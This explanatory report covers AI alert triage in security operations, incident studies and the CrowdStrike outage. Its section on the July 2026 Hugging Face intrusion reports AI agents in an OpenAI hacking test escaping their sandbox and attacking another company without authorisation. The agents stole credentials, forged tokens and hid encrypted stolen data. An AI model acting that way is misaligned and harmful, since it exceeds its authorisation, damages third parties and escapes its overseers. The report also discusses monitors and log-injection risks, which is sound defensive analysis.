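In one case, an employee's mail account had logged in seven times in three minutes from the same internal address. The Strategist proposed escalating the alert because the logins came too quickly for a person. The Adversary pointed out that there were no failed logins and no outside addresses, and that a mail program reconnecting would produce the same pattern. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

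On the same 1,247 alerts, again using GPT-4.1, AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and had an F1 of 0.958. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, close to the 18.0% that a perfect agent would have escalated, and about 12 of those escalations were false alarms. Each alert took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 US cents.

The research centre that Yang and colleagues measured would need far fewer analysts if AIDA performed as well there as in the test. With a false-alarm rate of 1.2%, AIDA would escalate about 155 harmless alerts a day out of the 13,200 left, along with the two or three linked to successful attacks. At five minutes per alert, two or three analysts could read these, instead of the 183 needed to read all 13,200. The model would cost around $1,400 a day. Nearly 99% of the escalated alerts would still be harmless, because attacks are much rarer at the centre than in the test.

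### What produced the improvement

The Judge overruled the Strategist on 31 of the 1,247 alerts, each time correctly closing a harmless alert that the Strategist had wanted to escalate. The review therefore prevented false alarms but didn't catch any attacks that the Strategist had dismissed. The rate of missed attacks had already fallen from 40.4% to 3.1% before the Adversary and the Judge were involved.

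A smaller experiment with 300 alerts supports the same conclusion. The Strategist had an F1 of 0.917 without the Adversary or the Judge, compared with 0.952 for the full system, which used more than five times as much text. The sample had only 54 attack alerts, so the difference in F1 could be due to chance.

The Strategist's instructions may explain much of its success. They state that an empty search isn't evidence that an alert is harmless, and that missing an attack is far worse than escalating a harmless alert. The paper doesn't print the instructions for the five simpler approaches, so a reader can't tell how much of AIDA's lead would remain if those approaches had received the same guidance. The Executor probably helped too, because only ten of AIDA's 225 attack investigations included an empty search, compared with at least 97 for each of the other approaches.

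AIDA didn't need a very large model. The full system scored 0.952 on the 300 alerts with Qwen3.5 9B, the same as with GPT-4.1. Qwen3.5 9B is a model that anyone can download, and it has 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). A model with 120 billion parameters reached only 0.717, and Llama 3.1 8B, which is about as large as the Qwen model, scored 0.098. A model far short of general AI can therefore do this task, although a SOC would have to test each candidate instead of choosing by size.

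### Two rules that would have scored higher

The paper's breakdown of the sample by detection rule gives a reason for caution. One Wazuh rule reports that a web server rejected a faulty request, and another reports repeated rejections from the same source. Together they raised 220 of the 225 attack alerts and not one of the harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules and dismissing everything else would have caught 220 attacks, missed five and raised no false alarms:

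F1 = 2 × 220 / (2 × 220 + 0 + 5) = 0.989

This calculation uses the paper's figures, but Tsegai and colleagues don't report it. The result beats AIDA's 0.958 without using a language model or running any searches.

Nobody could have chosen the two rules without seeing the answers, and they would work badly on a busy public website, where broken links and faulty programs cause such errors all day, so the calculation is no reason for a SOC to replace its agents with them. But it shows that an agent could do very well on this sample by learning that faulty web requests were suspicious, without joining any data. AIDA's instructions come close to including this lesson, with advice that for scanning, the contents of the alert are often the only signal. The researchers had adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same scenario.

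Nearly all the attack alerts came from two kinds of web scanning, one for hidden folders and one for weaknesses in WordPress, a program for running websites. One scan can set off dozens of alerts, and an analyst who receives any of them can find the rest. A miss rate of 40% per alert therefore doesn't mean a SOC would overlook 40% of attacks.

Only five attack alerts came from anything else. Three concerned a scan for network services, and two concerned an intruder gaining administrator rights on a machine. AIDA caught one of the five. The sample also included three attack alerts whose log entries differed from harmless ones only in the time and a process number, and AIDA missed all three. Telling them apart required looking at the surrounding events, which makes these alerts the sample's best test of combining evidence, though a small one.

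A further run used 337 alerts from another scenario with more varied attacks, including password cracking and data theft. AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts with two false alarms, for an F1 of 0.927. This is better evidence that its success extends beyond web scanning, although the paper doesn't report results for the simpler approaches on these alerts. For the attack alert it missed, the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in the logs and found only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge agreed with its verdict because they relied on the same incomplete evidence.

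ALERT-BENCH also tests a junior analyst's job. In the table of SOC roles in *From Hype to ROI* (2026), entry-level staff follow written procedures, while analysts with three to five years' experience handle correlation across systems. One scenario made up mostly of web scanning can't show whether that more senior work needs a language model.

### Following a trail through 57 log tables

*ExCyTIn-Bench*, by Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025), most of them at Microsoft, comes closer to that work. The team staged eight attacks on Alpine Ski House, a fictional company in Microsoft's cloud, and collected 57 tables of logs covering sign-ins, email, devices and cloud applications. An agent has to answer a question about one of the attacks by writing database queries. It isn't told in advance what the tables contain, so it has to explore them first.

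To write the questions, the researchers linked every alert to the accounts, machines and addresses in it. Two alerts that share an account are therefore two steps apart. Each question gives the agent details from one alert and asks for a fact connected to another. In one example, the shortest solution was to find a user's identifier and use it to look up an account number. The agent reached the same answer by a longer route through two email tables.

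A correct answer earns 1 point. A wrong answer earns partial credit if it contains something from an earlier step on the path. The step just before the answer is worth 0.4, the one before that 0.16, and so on. An agent that averages 0.6 may therefore have answered fewer than 60% of the questions correctly.

On the 589 test questions, GPT-4o, the oldest model in the comparison, averaged 0.293. The 2026 conference version of the paper reports 0.582 for GPT-5.1 and 0.606 for Claude Opus 4.5. Those two models already have several successors, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best current models can do. But the rise from 0.293 to 0.606 is substantial, and the researchers think the models are unlikely to have seen the questions during training.

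Claude Opus 4.5 did best on an attack in which intruders compromised business email and took over an account. It averaged 0.825 on the questions about that attack, which resembles the clerk's case. No model averaged more than 0.506 on an intrusion that began with a phishing link and then compromised the system controlling the company's accounts.

The agents relied heavily on existing detectors. In an experiment, GPT-4o scored 0.260 with both alerts and raw logs, 0.213 with only the raw logs, and 0.459 with only the alerts. The researchers expected this because they had built the questions from alerts. The result still suggests that a model connects the steps of an incident more easily when other tools have already flagged them. That would have been little help in the clerk's case, where several steps raised no alert.

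Letting GPT-4o try each question up to three times raised its score to as high as 0.563, but only because the test flagged its wrong answers. An analyst's software doesn't get that feedback during a real intrusion.

ExCyTIn-Bench shows that language models can follow evidence across domains, and that newer ones do it better. But finding the links doesn't necessarily require a language model, since ordinary software built the answer key by matching the names that alerts had in common, much as the SIEM rules and graph programs described earlier do. The models' advantage was being able to start from a question in plain English and find their way through tables nobody had explained to them.

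*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) tested a team of agents on records of real investigations involving cloud accounts, file storage and endpoints. For alerts that needed action, the team reached an F1 of 0.78, compared with 0.66 for a single agent with the same tools. Its false-positive rate was 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for the single agent, but it took a median of 152 seconds per alert, more than three times as long. Several of the researchers work for Fluency Security, which has an interest in such results. Some of the system's criteria are simple rules, such as flagging two logins more than 500 miles apart when nobody could have travelled between them in time. As with any agent that reads logs, an attacker could plant text in them to mislead the system.

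According to Tsegai and colleagues, the CyberSOCEval benchmark covers malware analysis and reasoning about reports on attackers, so it has little bearing on joining alerts.

### How working analysts use language models

At work, analysts have mostly used language models for smaller tasks. In *LLMs in the SOC* (2025), Singh, Tariq and colleagues examined 3,090 requests that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 over ten months from May 2023. In 31% of the requests, analysts asked for help understanding or writing a computer command, often by pasting one in and asking what it did. Another 22% asked for help with wording, and 11% concerned code or search patterns. Three quarters of the conversations with more than one request had only two or three.

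Digitalisation World's *Enhancing cybersecurity with ChatGPT-4* reports that only 4% of analysts' requests to GPT-4 were for a direct answer. CSIRO, the Australian research agency that took part in the study, concludes that analysts preferred evidence and context for their own decisions. That may be true, but GPT-4 was not connected to eSentire's systems, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data. They could hardly have asked it to investigate an alert when it had no access to the surrounding evidence. The analysts combined the evidence themselves and used the model to explain individual pieces.

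Other practitioners are wary of giving models more responsibility. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports a study of 25 people in various SOC roles. Most valued language models for repetitive work such as writing reports, but a majority rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. A central worry was that analysts would rely on them too much.

There is less evidence on whether models make analysts faster or more accurate. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, lists a 2023 study of HuntGPT in which investigation time fell by 37%, but notes the study's limited scale. In a study by Kramer and colleagues with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, written summaries that a model produced alone often left out critical details or contained errors, while those that people wrote with a model's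 help could take less effort and read better. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe these results in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* and also report a longer trial of their own.

Two of the researchers worked for 14 months as junior analysts in a large university's SOC. They found that analysts spent much of a shift copying values from one system into the next, serving as "the integration layer". For a typical alert, an analyst checked whether an outside address was malicious, searched the SIEM for the internal address that had contacted it, found out which device had that address at the time, and looked up the device's owner.

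The researchers built an agent called the Companion to do these lookups and draft a report. It ran on the SOC's own hardware, mostly with a 30-billion-parameter model, and could read the university's systems but not change them. A conventional script could also follow this chain of lookups, but analysts can change an agent's procedure by rewriting its instructions in plain English, and several did.

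Six experienced analysts used the Companion on 108 alerts between late April and July 2026. In the first four weeks they used it on only three, because they didn't trust its written summaries of what other systems contained. The researchers then had it attach screenshots of the original pages, which the text-only model couldn't have invented, and the analysts used it on 105 more alerts.

Analysts reused at least part of the Companion's text in 91% of cases but kept its verdict in only 67%. Banstola and colleagues estimate that the Companion saved its heaviest users 30–50% of the time spent on an alert, but they had no control group and compared measured times with analysts' recollections of how long manual work took. Analysts also chose which alerts to give it, so the saving across a whole queue could be smaller.

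The researchers also had no independent way to check who was right when the analyst and the Companion disagreed. In seven cases the Companion called an alert malicious and the analyst closed it as benign. The researchers consider only one of these a clear error by the Companion. In that case, the alert's background notes included a link to a known piece of malware, and the Companion reported the malware as though it had been on the machine. They regard the other six as judgement calls.

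The Companion was more often undecided. It rated 40 alerts as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of those 26 involved a connection to a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. On a company's network, this might well indicate an intruder, but students at this university run their own devices and often set up such connections. The analysts knew this, but the information wasn't in any of the systems the Companion could search. Adding it to the Companion's instructions would take one sentence but, like any exemption, would leave a small gap in coverage.

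## Hugging Face, July 2026: an AI intruder and an AI alert system

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. Hugging Face was already using a language model to triage its security alerts, so the intrusion tested that system against a real attacker.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was measuring how well its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, an academic benchmark built on 898 real software flaws, and had reduced the models' usual refusals to see their full ability. Without human direction, the agents got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, apparently because they expected to find the benchmark's solutions there. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, which did most of the work.

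### A weekend inside Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) is a timeline of the attack, based on about 17,600 agent actions between 9 and 13 July. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents had worked from an outside server that they had taken over. While stopping the attack, Hugging Face's responders retrieved some of the agents' logs from that server, and they later matched them with the company's own. Hugging Face's detectors would therefore have recorded only some of the 17,600 actions at the time.

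noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the actions down by day. The agents carried out 4,914 of them on 9 and 10 July, before they had extracted anything from Hugging Face's production systems. Another 7,677, or 44%, came on Saturday 11 July.

The table combines times from noze's summary and the technical report OpenAI published in August. A cluster is a group of computers that one piece of software manages together.

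| Boundary | First crossed (UTC) | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset processing | 11 July, 04:38 | A dataset's settings could make the service return files from its own machine and, by 16:07, run the agents' code |
| Cloud credentials | 11 July, 05:04 | The machines that processed datasets kept secret keys in their settings |
| Cluster | 11 July, 19:53 | One component's account could start programs with full control of a machine |
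| Internal network | 11 July, 21:23 | The agents found a key to the company's private network among the secrets they stole |
| Other clusters | 11 July, 22:43 | Several clusters shared one credential with administrator rights |
| Source code | 12–13 July | Stolen credentials allowed changes to private code |

These are ordinary weaknesses, and fixing them doesn't require AI. The most damaging was the shared credential. Hugging Face managed access to its clusters through one tool and had mistakenly given that tool's credential full administrator rights on all of them. Hatagale writes in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* that the agents used the credential to take control of two clusters within a second. If each cluster had used its own limited credential, the agents would have needed to steal one for each.

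The agents also stole a signing key and used it to make valid identity tokens, as Storm-0558 had done in 2023.

Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to hold material from ExploitGym or CyberGym, a related benchmark. OpenAI adds that the agents downloaded four private collections of source code. They also proposed a change to Hugging Face's private code, but it never reached a released product.

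The agents seem to have avoided causing damage. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agents sent every destructive command to the cloud provider in a mode that only simulates the result. The outcome is therefore a poor guide to the damage a hostile intruder with the same access could have done that weekend.

### An alert with the wrong priority

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits AI with detecting the intrusion. The company's anomaly detection uses a language model to separate likely attacks from routine noise, and "it was the correlation of those signals that flagged the compromise". By this account, software joined the separate records, leaving no context gap.

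Summaries of the later timeline disagree about whether anything combined the detectors' signals. noze reports that several detectors, including the SIEM, produced signals but nothing correlated them during the attack. Hatagale, who writes for the security company SecureLayer7, reports that the AI system did combine the signals but didn't raise the alert's severity or page the on-call team. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) agrees with Hatagale.

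Hatagale and ZenML's version is more likely to be right. noze says the correlation was missing because the alerts' severity was too low, but low severity would only explain why nobody looked at a finding that already existed. Hugging Face also said in its first statement that a serious signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which fits a repair to paging that had failed. The company has a commercial interest in showing AI catching an intruder, but it gains nothing by admitting that the warning then went unread.

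The main failure was therefore a hand-off gap, as at Target, but here software gave the alert too low a priority, so it didn't reach the on-call staff promptly.

There may have been a context gap earlier in the attack. Rob T. Lee writes in an article for SANS, a security training institute, that the agents' exploration showed up as low-confidence probes, each too minor to escalate. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, published a post-mortem on 28 July that Lee helped write and Hugging Face's responders reviewed. If Lee is right about the probes, the detectors at first had only separate fragments, like those in the clerk's case, and the triage system connected them later.

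Better detection of single steps would probably not have solved the problem, because Hugging Face had signals of its own and another medium-priority alert could have gone unread too. Elastic, which sells detection software, matches the stages of the attack to rules its customers can already switch on, but it did so with hindsight.

Paging someone whenever several detectors point to the same machine, whatever the severity, would cause too many false alarms. If the system finds two such cases a night and a real intrusion happens once a year, the on-call staff will get about 730 pages for each real intrusion and will soon stop trusting them. The severity rating therefore has to be good, which requires knowing what a machine does and what an intruder could reach from it. An unusual program matters more on a machine that processes outsiders' datasets and holds keys to the cluster. An inventory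 could supply much of that information.

Lee recommends decoys, such as fake credentials and servers that no employee has a reason to use. An AI agent can't easily tell them from real ones, and they raise few false alarms because ordinary work rarely touches them. Since attacks are rare, this low false alarm rate makes a decoy's alert far more likely to indicate a real attack than an alert about an unusual login, so a company can justify waking someone for it.

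### How quickly people had to respond

The agents first extracted data at 04:38 on Saturday. Their last recovered action was about 58 hours later, at 14:14 on Monday, after Hugging Face's staff had cut network access. The State Department and Marks and Spencer each took about two days to notice human intruders.

A prompt page on Saturday might have let someone act in time. The agents started running code at 16:07, took full control of a machine at 19:53 and used the shared credential at 22:43. If the system had paged someone at 16:30, and that person had needed an hour to reach a computer and another to understand the alert, they could have acted at 18:30, before the agents controlled the machine. If the page had come only when the agents joined the private network at 21:23, the same person would have been ready at 23:23, too late to protect the other clusters. None of the three summaries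 gives the time when the software combined the signals, so it isn't clear which scenario is closer to what was possible.

On Saturday the agents averaged one action every 11 seconds. At a minute per action, reading them as they happened would have occupied more than five analysts around the clock. The responders didn't need to read every action to stop the attack. According to ZenML, they worked out that the agents had come in through the dataset service, shut that service down and cut access to the internal network. People can make those decisions within an hour or two if they know an attack is under way.

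This holds only as long as an intruder needs hours to spread from the first machine to the others. If the agents had needed ten minutes, a person woken by a page would have been too late, and software would have had to isolate the machine before anyone reviewed the alert. FireEye's automatic deletion feature gave Target a similar option in 2013. Automatic action risks interrupting legitimate work, which may be acceptable for one dataset-processing machine but not for a system that every customer depends on.

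The intruder at Hugging Face was also unusually noisy. Most of its 17,600 actions failed, and Hatagale counts only 56, or 0.3%, that took data out. The failures made the successful steps harder to find, but they also gave the detectors many more chances to catch the intrusion. If each action had a one-in-a-thousand chance of raising an alert, the roughly 12,700 actions from Saturday to Monday would raise about 13 alerts, while the five steps of the clerk's intrusion would most likely raise none. A system that detects a swarm of agents may therefore still miss one person quietly using a stolen password.

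Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Hugging Face's lesson that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". A human intruder might have missed the shared credential or given up before reaching it. Agents that can keep going through thousands of failed attempts are more likely to find such a mistake, so removing these mistakes has become more valuable, whether a person or an AI reads the alerts.

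Other defenders can use the attack as a test. Hugging Face has published a replay of the 17,613 actions in nine phases. Hatagale suggests running detectors against such a replay and recording which action first triggers each one, and whether legitimate dataset jobs also trigger it. A detector that first fires at action 5,000 would have caught the agents early on Saturday, while one that first fires at action 17,000 would have been of little use. This comparison could show whether a language model connects the signals sooner than a SIEM rule or a provenance graph does. The published accounts of the incident don't establish that.

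### Investigating with an open-weight model

After the attack, Hugging Face had to work out what the attacking agents had touched and which credentials they had stolen. Reading all 17,600 actions at one minute each would take a person about 293 hours, or nearly ten working weeks at six hours a day. The company used language-model agents to reconstruct the timeline and list the stolen credentials. It estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days.

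Responders first tried using leading commercial models over the internet, submitting the agents' commands and attack code. This failed because the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone preparing one, and blocked much of the work. noze, ZenML and Hatagale all name the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so no outside provider could block the requests. Running the model in-house also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

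The agents had cut the stolen data into pieces, compressed and encrypted them, and spread them across public websites. A plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. GLM-5.2 helped the responders work out the encoding and recover the key, which the agents had accidentally left in their own logs, and this revealed the rest. An ordinary program can decode everything once the scheme is known, but nobody could have written that program before the attack, because the agents improvised the scheme.

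GLM-5.2 pieced together evidence in a format nobody had prepared it for, which a fixed procedure could not have done. This is the case's strongest support for general-purpose models. A skilled analyst could probably have worked out the encoding too, but would have taken longer. The model had an advantage over the triage system, since the responders already knew they were looking at an attack and had the intruder's own logs.

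Some questions still remained open. According to Lee, the logs were full of the agents' own commentary and of benchmark code that looked exactly like rootkits, malicious programs that hide inside an operating system. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies instead of trying to work out which of these programs were real rootkits. Rebuilding probably took less work, and it shows that responders don't always need a complete reconstruction of the attack before they act.

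It isn't clear how much the refusals delayed the response. Hugging Face says it isn't arguing against safeguards on commercial models, and there is a good reason for them, since a criminal could send the same material and claim to be a responder. Lee thinks applying to a provider for an exception is no substitute for a model the team has already tested. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also warns responders not to assume their tools will accept real attack material.

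Hugging Face can follow this advice more easily than most organisations because it works with AI models every day and could deploy one during an emergency. A hospital would have to arrange access to a model beforehand, perhaps through an outside security firm, and test it on old incidents. Otherwise it might discover during an attack that the model isn't capable enough.

### Two companies, one incident

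While Hugging Face was investigating, OpenAI had evidence about the same agents without realising it. The table is based on OpenAI's technical report, except for Hugging Face's findings up to 16 July.

| Date | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert shows scanning inside its research systems; staff trace it to an ExploitGym test and let the test continue | No known warning |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal service | No known warning |
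| 11–13 July | The tests are running again | Agents break into its production systems |
| 16–17 July | Reads about the break-in and asks whether its own data is affected | Knows that AI agents attacked it, but not whose |
| 19 July | An alert shows unusual requests by accounts in its research systems | Investigation continues |
| 20 July | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Has already replaced two of them |

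Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, uses a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference to reconstruct how the companies made the connection. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials that OpenAI had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, because an intruder had used them in the attack. According to OpenAI's report, Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and an account, on a third company's service, that OpenAI was already investigating.

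Connecting the two investigations therefore required comparing credentials, a server name and an account name, which any database or two people on the phone could do. Neither company had the other's logs, so exchanging records would have helped more than better reasoning inside either one. The companies had been in contact on 17 July, but OpenAI asked only as a worried customer. If Hugging Face had already found the server name by then, mentioning it could have saved three days.

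Companies have good reasons not to share such details widely. A list of stolen credentials is dangerous if any of them still work, and a server name may reveal a customer. Companies can avoid some of these risks by exchanging fingerprints, short codes computed from each credential that show whether two companies have the same one without revealing it. But someone must first suspect that the other company has something to compare.

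OpenAI also had hand-off gaps. On 27 June its responders worked out that agents in an ExploitGym test were using an internal service as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. When the service failed a week later, the incident response leaders didn't understand that the agents had been communicating with one another, or why it mattered. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet again the next day.

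Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings or failed to act on them, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) takes a similar view. On 27 June, the staff had enough information, and enough skill at connecting it, to find the cause of the alert, but they underestimated what the agents might do next. They had little experience to go on. OpenAI describes the later attack as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking others without authorisation.

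Outsiders have examined only part of this. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike to check its main findings, and asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. But according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI limited their review to events between 7 and 13 July. The public therefore depends largely on OpenAI's account of the decision of 27 June, the repair of 5 July and the discovery of the link on 20 July, although the company had little reason to invent unflattering details. In late July, noze noted that Hugging Face's account also lacked independent forensic confirmation.

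OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had already studied that attack, so the monitor could do worse on an unfamiliar one. An earlier alert would also have achieved little if the staff had again decided to let the test run.

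Under a new rule that addresses that decision more directly, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. On 27 June, the default was to let the test continue unless staff had a reason to stop it. The company is also building software to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

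## Tool sprawl, single platforms and the CrowdStrike outage of 2024

Many security companies propose a simpler way to close the gaps between tools by owning fewer of them and buying most from one supplier. Tool sprawl, the build-up of separate security products in one organisation, creates many boundaries where a warning can fail to pass from one product to another. Using a single supplier can remove some of these boundaries, but one mistake by that supplier, such as CrowdStrike's in July 2024, can then affect every computer at once.

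### Counting the tools

The average organisation uses 83 security products from 29 vendors, according to IBM (2025). For the study, IBM and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,000 executives in 21 industries and 18 countries between July and September 2024. IBM published it in partnership with Palo Alto Networks, and both companies sell the kind of consolidation the study recommends.

Gartner, a research firm that advises technology buyers, gives a lower number. CybelAngel's *How to Avoid Cybersecurity Tool Sprawl and Resource Waste* cites Gartner's 2025 research as finding an average of 45 tools, and Coro's *The Hidden Cost of Fragmented Stacks* (2026) cites it as finding 43 in large enterprises. CybelAngel and Coro are security vendors too. SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity tool sprawl is out of control* cites estimates of 70 to 90. The counts probably differ partly because a package with five functions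 can count as one tool or five.

Counts of vendors vary even more. In a 2022 Gartner survey described in Security Buyer's *Gartner*, 57% of organisations used fewer than ten security vendors, and 75% were pursuing consolidation, up from 29% in 2020. But SiliconANGLE cites another survey in which 51% of respondents expected to add security providers over the next year and only 9% expected to have fewer. A company can intend to consolidate and still buy a new product whenever a new problem appears.

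The difference between 45 and 83 tools matters a great deal if every tool has to exchange data directly with every other, because *n* tools form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. That makes 990 pairs for 45 tools and 3,403 for 83. If each connection took two days a year to maintain, 83 tools would need about 31 people working 220 days each. Sending everything to a shared log store, or SIEM, takes only 83 connections, which one person could maintain in about nine months. A SIEM therefore removes most of the apparent burden of sprawl, although someone still has to match the names and account numbers inside it.

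### Do fewer tools mean shorter breaches?

*Capturing the cybersecurity dividend*, a survey by the IBM Institute for Business Value, reports that organisations with consolidated security platforms detected incidents 72 days sooner on average and contained them 84 days sooner. They also reported an average return of 101% on their security investment, compared with 28% for organisations that had not started consolidating.

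This is weak evidence that consolidation shortens breaches. The researchers scored each organisation by averaging its executives' answers to four questions about their own progress, then compared the scores with outcomes the same executives reported. An executive who is proud of a new platform may rate both generously. One of the questions asked how well and how regularly the organisation removed outdated products, which is a sign of good management however many suppliers it uses. A well-run company would score highly and might also catch intruders quickly for reasons unrelated to consolidation.

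Among organisations that had adopted a platform, 80% said they had full visibility into potential weaknesses and threats, compared with 28% of the others. These answers have a similar weakness, because an organisation with a coverage gap may not know it has one. A stronger study would follow companies before and after they consolidated, compare them with similar companies that did not, and time both groups' responses to the same staged attacks.

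The case for a platform holds without this survey. A company that makes the email filter, the endpoint software and the login detector can use one identifier for the clerk in all three, so nobody has to maintain tables that translate between them. Collecting both cloud and endpoint records also helped Sophos in MITRE's test. A hospital with two security staff can learn one system thoroughly, but it can't tune and monitor 45 separate tools. TechTarget's *Too many 'point'less tools* argues that organisations should use what they have more efficiently instead of chasing marginal improvements in detection. The clerk's intrusion fits that argument, because a slightly better detector in any one domain would probably still have missed it.

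Buying from one supplier doesn't guarantee that the parts work together. The IBM Institute for Business Value, which favours platforms, warns that many are a single screen over products that still operate independently. Microsoft wrote both the code library and the mail system that failed to work together properly in 2023. Buyers may also give up better specialist products. Gartner's *Simplify Cybersecurity With a Platform Consolidation Framework* (2024) finds that organisations tend to consolidate where they can accept that loss. Sellers may not mention these drawbacks, since, according to CFO Dive, Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, Microsoft and others are competing to replace large customers' specialist suppliers.

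### A missing twenty-first value

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, includes EDR software called a sensor. Part of the sensor runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can observe every program and block malicious ones. An error in an ordinary program usually stops only that program, but an error in the kernel can crash the whole computer.

CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) describes two kinds of update. The first was new versions of the sensor, which went to CrowdStrike's own machines, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The second was Rapid Response Content, separate files that defined the behaviour the sensor looked for. CrowdStrike sent these out quickly, without the same gradual release or the same options for customers to delay them.

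The fault began in February 2024, when CrowdStrike added a feature for detecting attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the feature's definition listed 21 fields for a detection rule to check, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm at first because the early rules had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the sensor never read the missing value.

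On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. A program called the Content Validator checked them against the definition, which had 21 fields, and approved them. On customers' computers, the sensor then tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, reached an invalid memory address and crashed Windows.

The outage came from an interpretation gap inside one supplier's product, where the validator worked with 21 fields and the sensor with 20. CrowdStrike had run 12 automated test cases and a stress test, and four earlier updates had worked on customers' machines in March and April. None of these required the sensor to read the 21st value, so repeating them would not have exposed the fault. A single test with a specific value in that field would have exposed it. A program that compared the two field counts would also have found the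 mismatch, so advanced AI was not needed.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many of these devices belonged to organisations that run critical services. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Windows machines that were offline during that time were unaffected, as were Macs and Linux computers.

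Withdrawing the file didn't fix computers that had already crashed. Staff initially repaired machines by hand, and CrowdStrike introduced automated methods on 22 July. By 29 July about 99% of the usual number of Windows sensors were online again, and the remaining shortfall was within normal weekly variation.

| What went wrong | What CrowdStrike changed |
|---|---|
| The definition and the sensor's code had different numbers of fields | A check now compares the numbers when CrowdStrike builds the sensor |
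| The sensor could read past the end of the list | The sensor checks the list's length first |
| The validator relied on the faulty definition | New checks reject rules that need more values than the sensor supplies |
| Tests used only a wildcard in the 21st field | Tests try a specific value in every field |
| The file went to all customers at once | Files go to small groups first, and customers can choose when and where to install them |

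The first four changes make this kind of mistake less likely. Gradual release is more valuable because it also limits the damage from mistakes nobody anticipated. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 0.1% of the affected machines and waited an hour, about 8,500 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

While a supplier waits, an attacker might use a new technique against the many customers who still lack the rule that detects it. A supplier may reasonably skip the wait when criminals are already breaking into its customers' systems. But CrowdStrike describes the July file as part of regular operations, intended to gather data on possible new techniques, so a delay of a few hours would probably have done little harm.

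### One product on every machine

Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which a single cause disables several things at once, including some meant to back each other up. A company may keep a spare server in another city, but if both servers run the same sensor and receive the same faulty file, both crash.

Using two suppliers reduces this risk in some arrangements and increases it in others. Suppose a company has 10,000 computers, and each supplier independently has a 1% chance per year of releasing an update that crashes every machine running its product.

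| Arrangement | Chance of losing all machines | Chance of losing exactly half | Average machines lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One product on all 10,000 | 1% | 0% | 100 |
| Each product on a different 5,000 | 0.01% | 1.98% | 100 |
| Both products on all 10,000 | 1.99% | 0% | 199 |

Splitting the machines replaces a rare total outage with partial outages that happen about twice as often, so it doesn't reduce the average loss. It is still worthwhile when losing everything is more than twice as bad as losing half. A hospital with half its computers can still look up patients' records, so it has a stronger reason to split them than an office that can close for the day. The split also has to account for how the systems depend on each other. If all the login servers are in one half, an outage there may lock staff out of the other half as well.

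Putting both products on every machine may catch more attacks, but it nearly doubles the chance of a crash. Either two-supplier arrangement also requires the company to buy, tune and connect two products.

### Do different products miss the same attacks?

Separate tools are also worth more if they miss different attacks. Two old experiments measured how often this happened. In the first, Frei's *Correlation Of Detection Failures* (2013) analysed tests of 37 products from 24 vendors by NSS Labs, a company that evaluated security products. The tests used up to 1,711 exploits (code or data that takes advantage of software flaws). No product detected every exploit in its test, and only 3% of the 606 pairs of products that Frei examined detected them all between them.

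| Type of product | Missed by one product, on average | Expected for a pair if misses were independent | Missed by both products in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network devices | 5.8% | About 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Endpoint products | 45.4% | About 21% | 26.0% |

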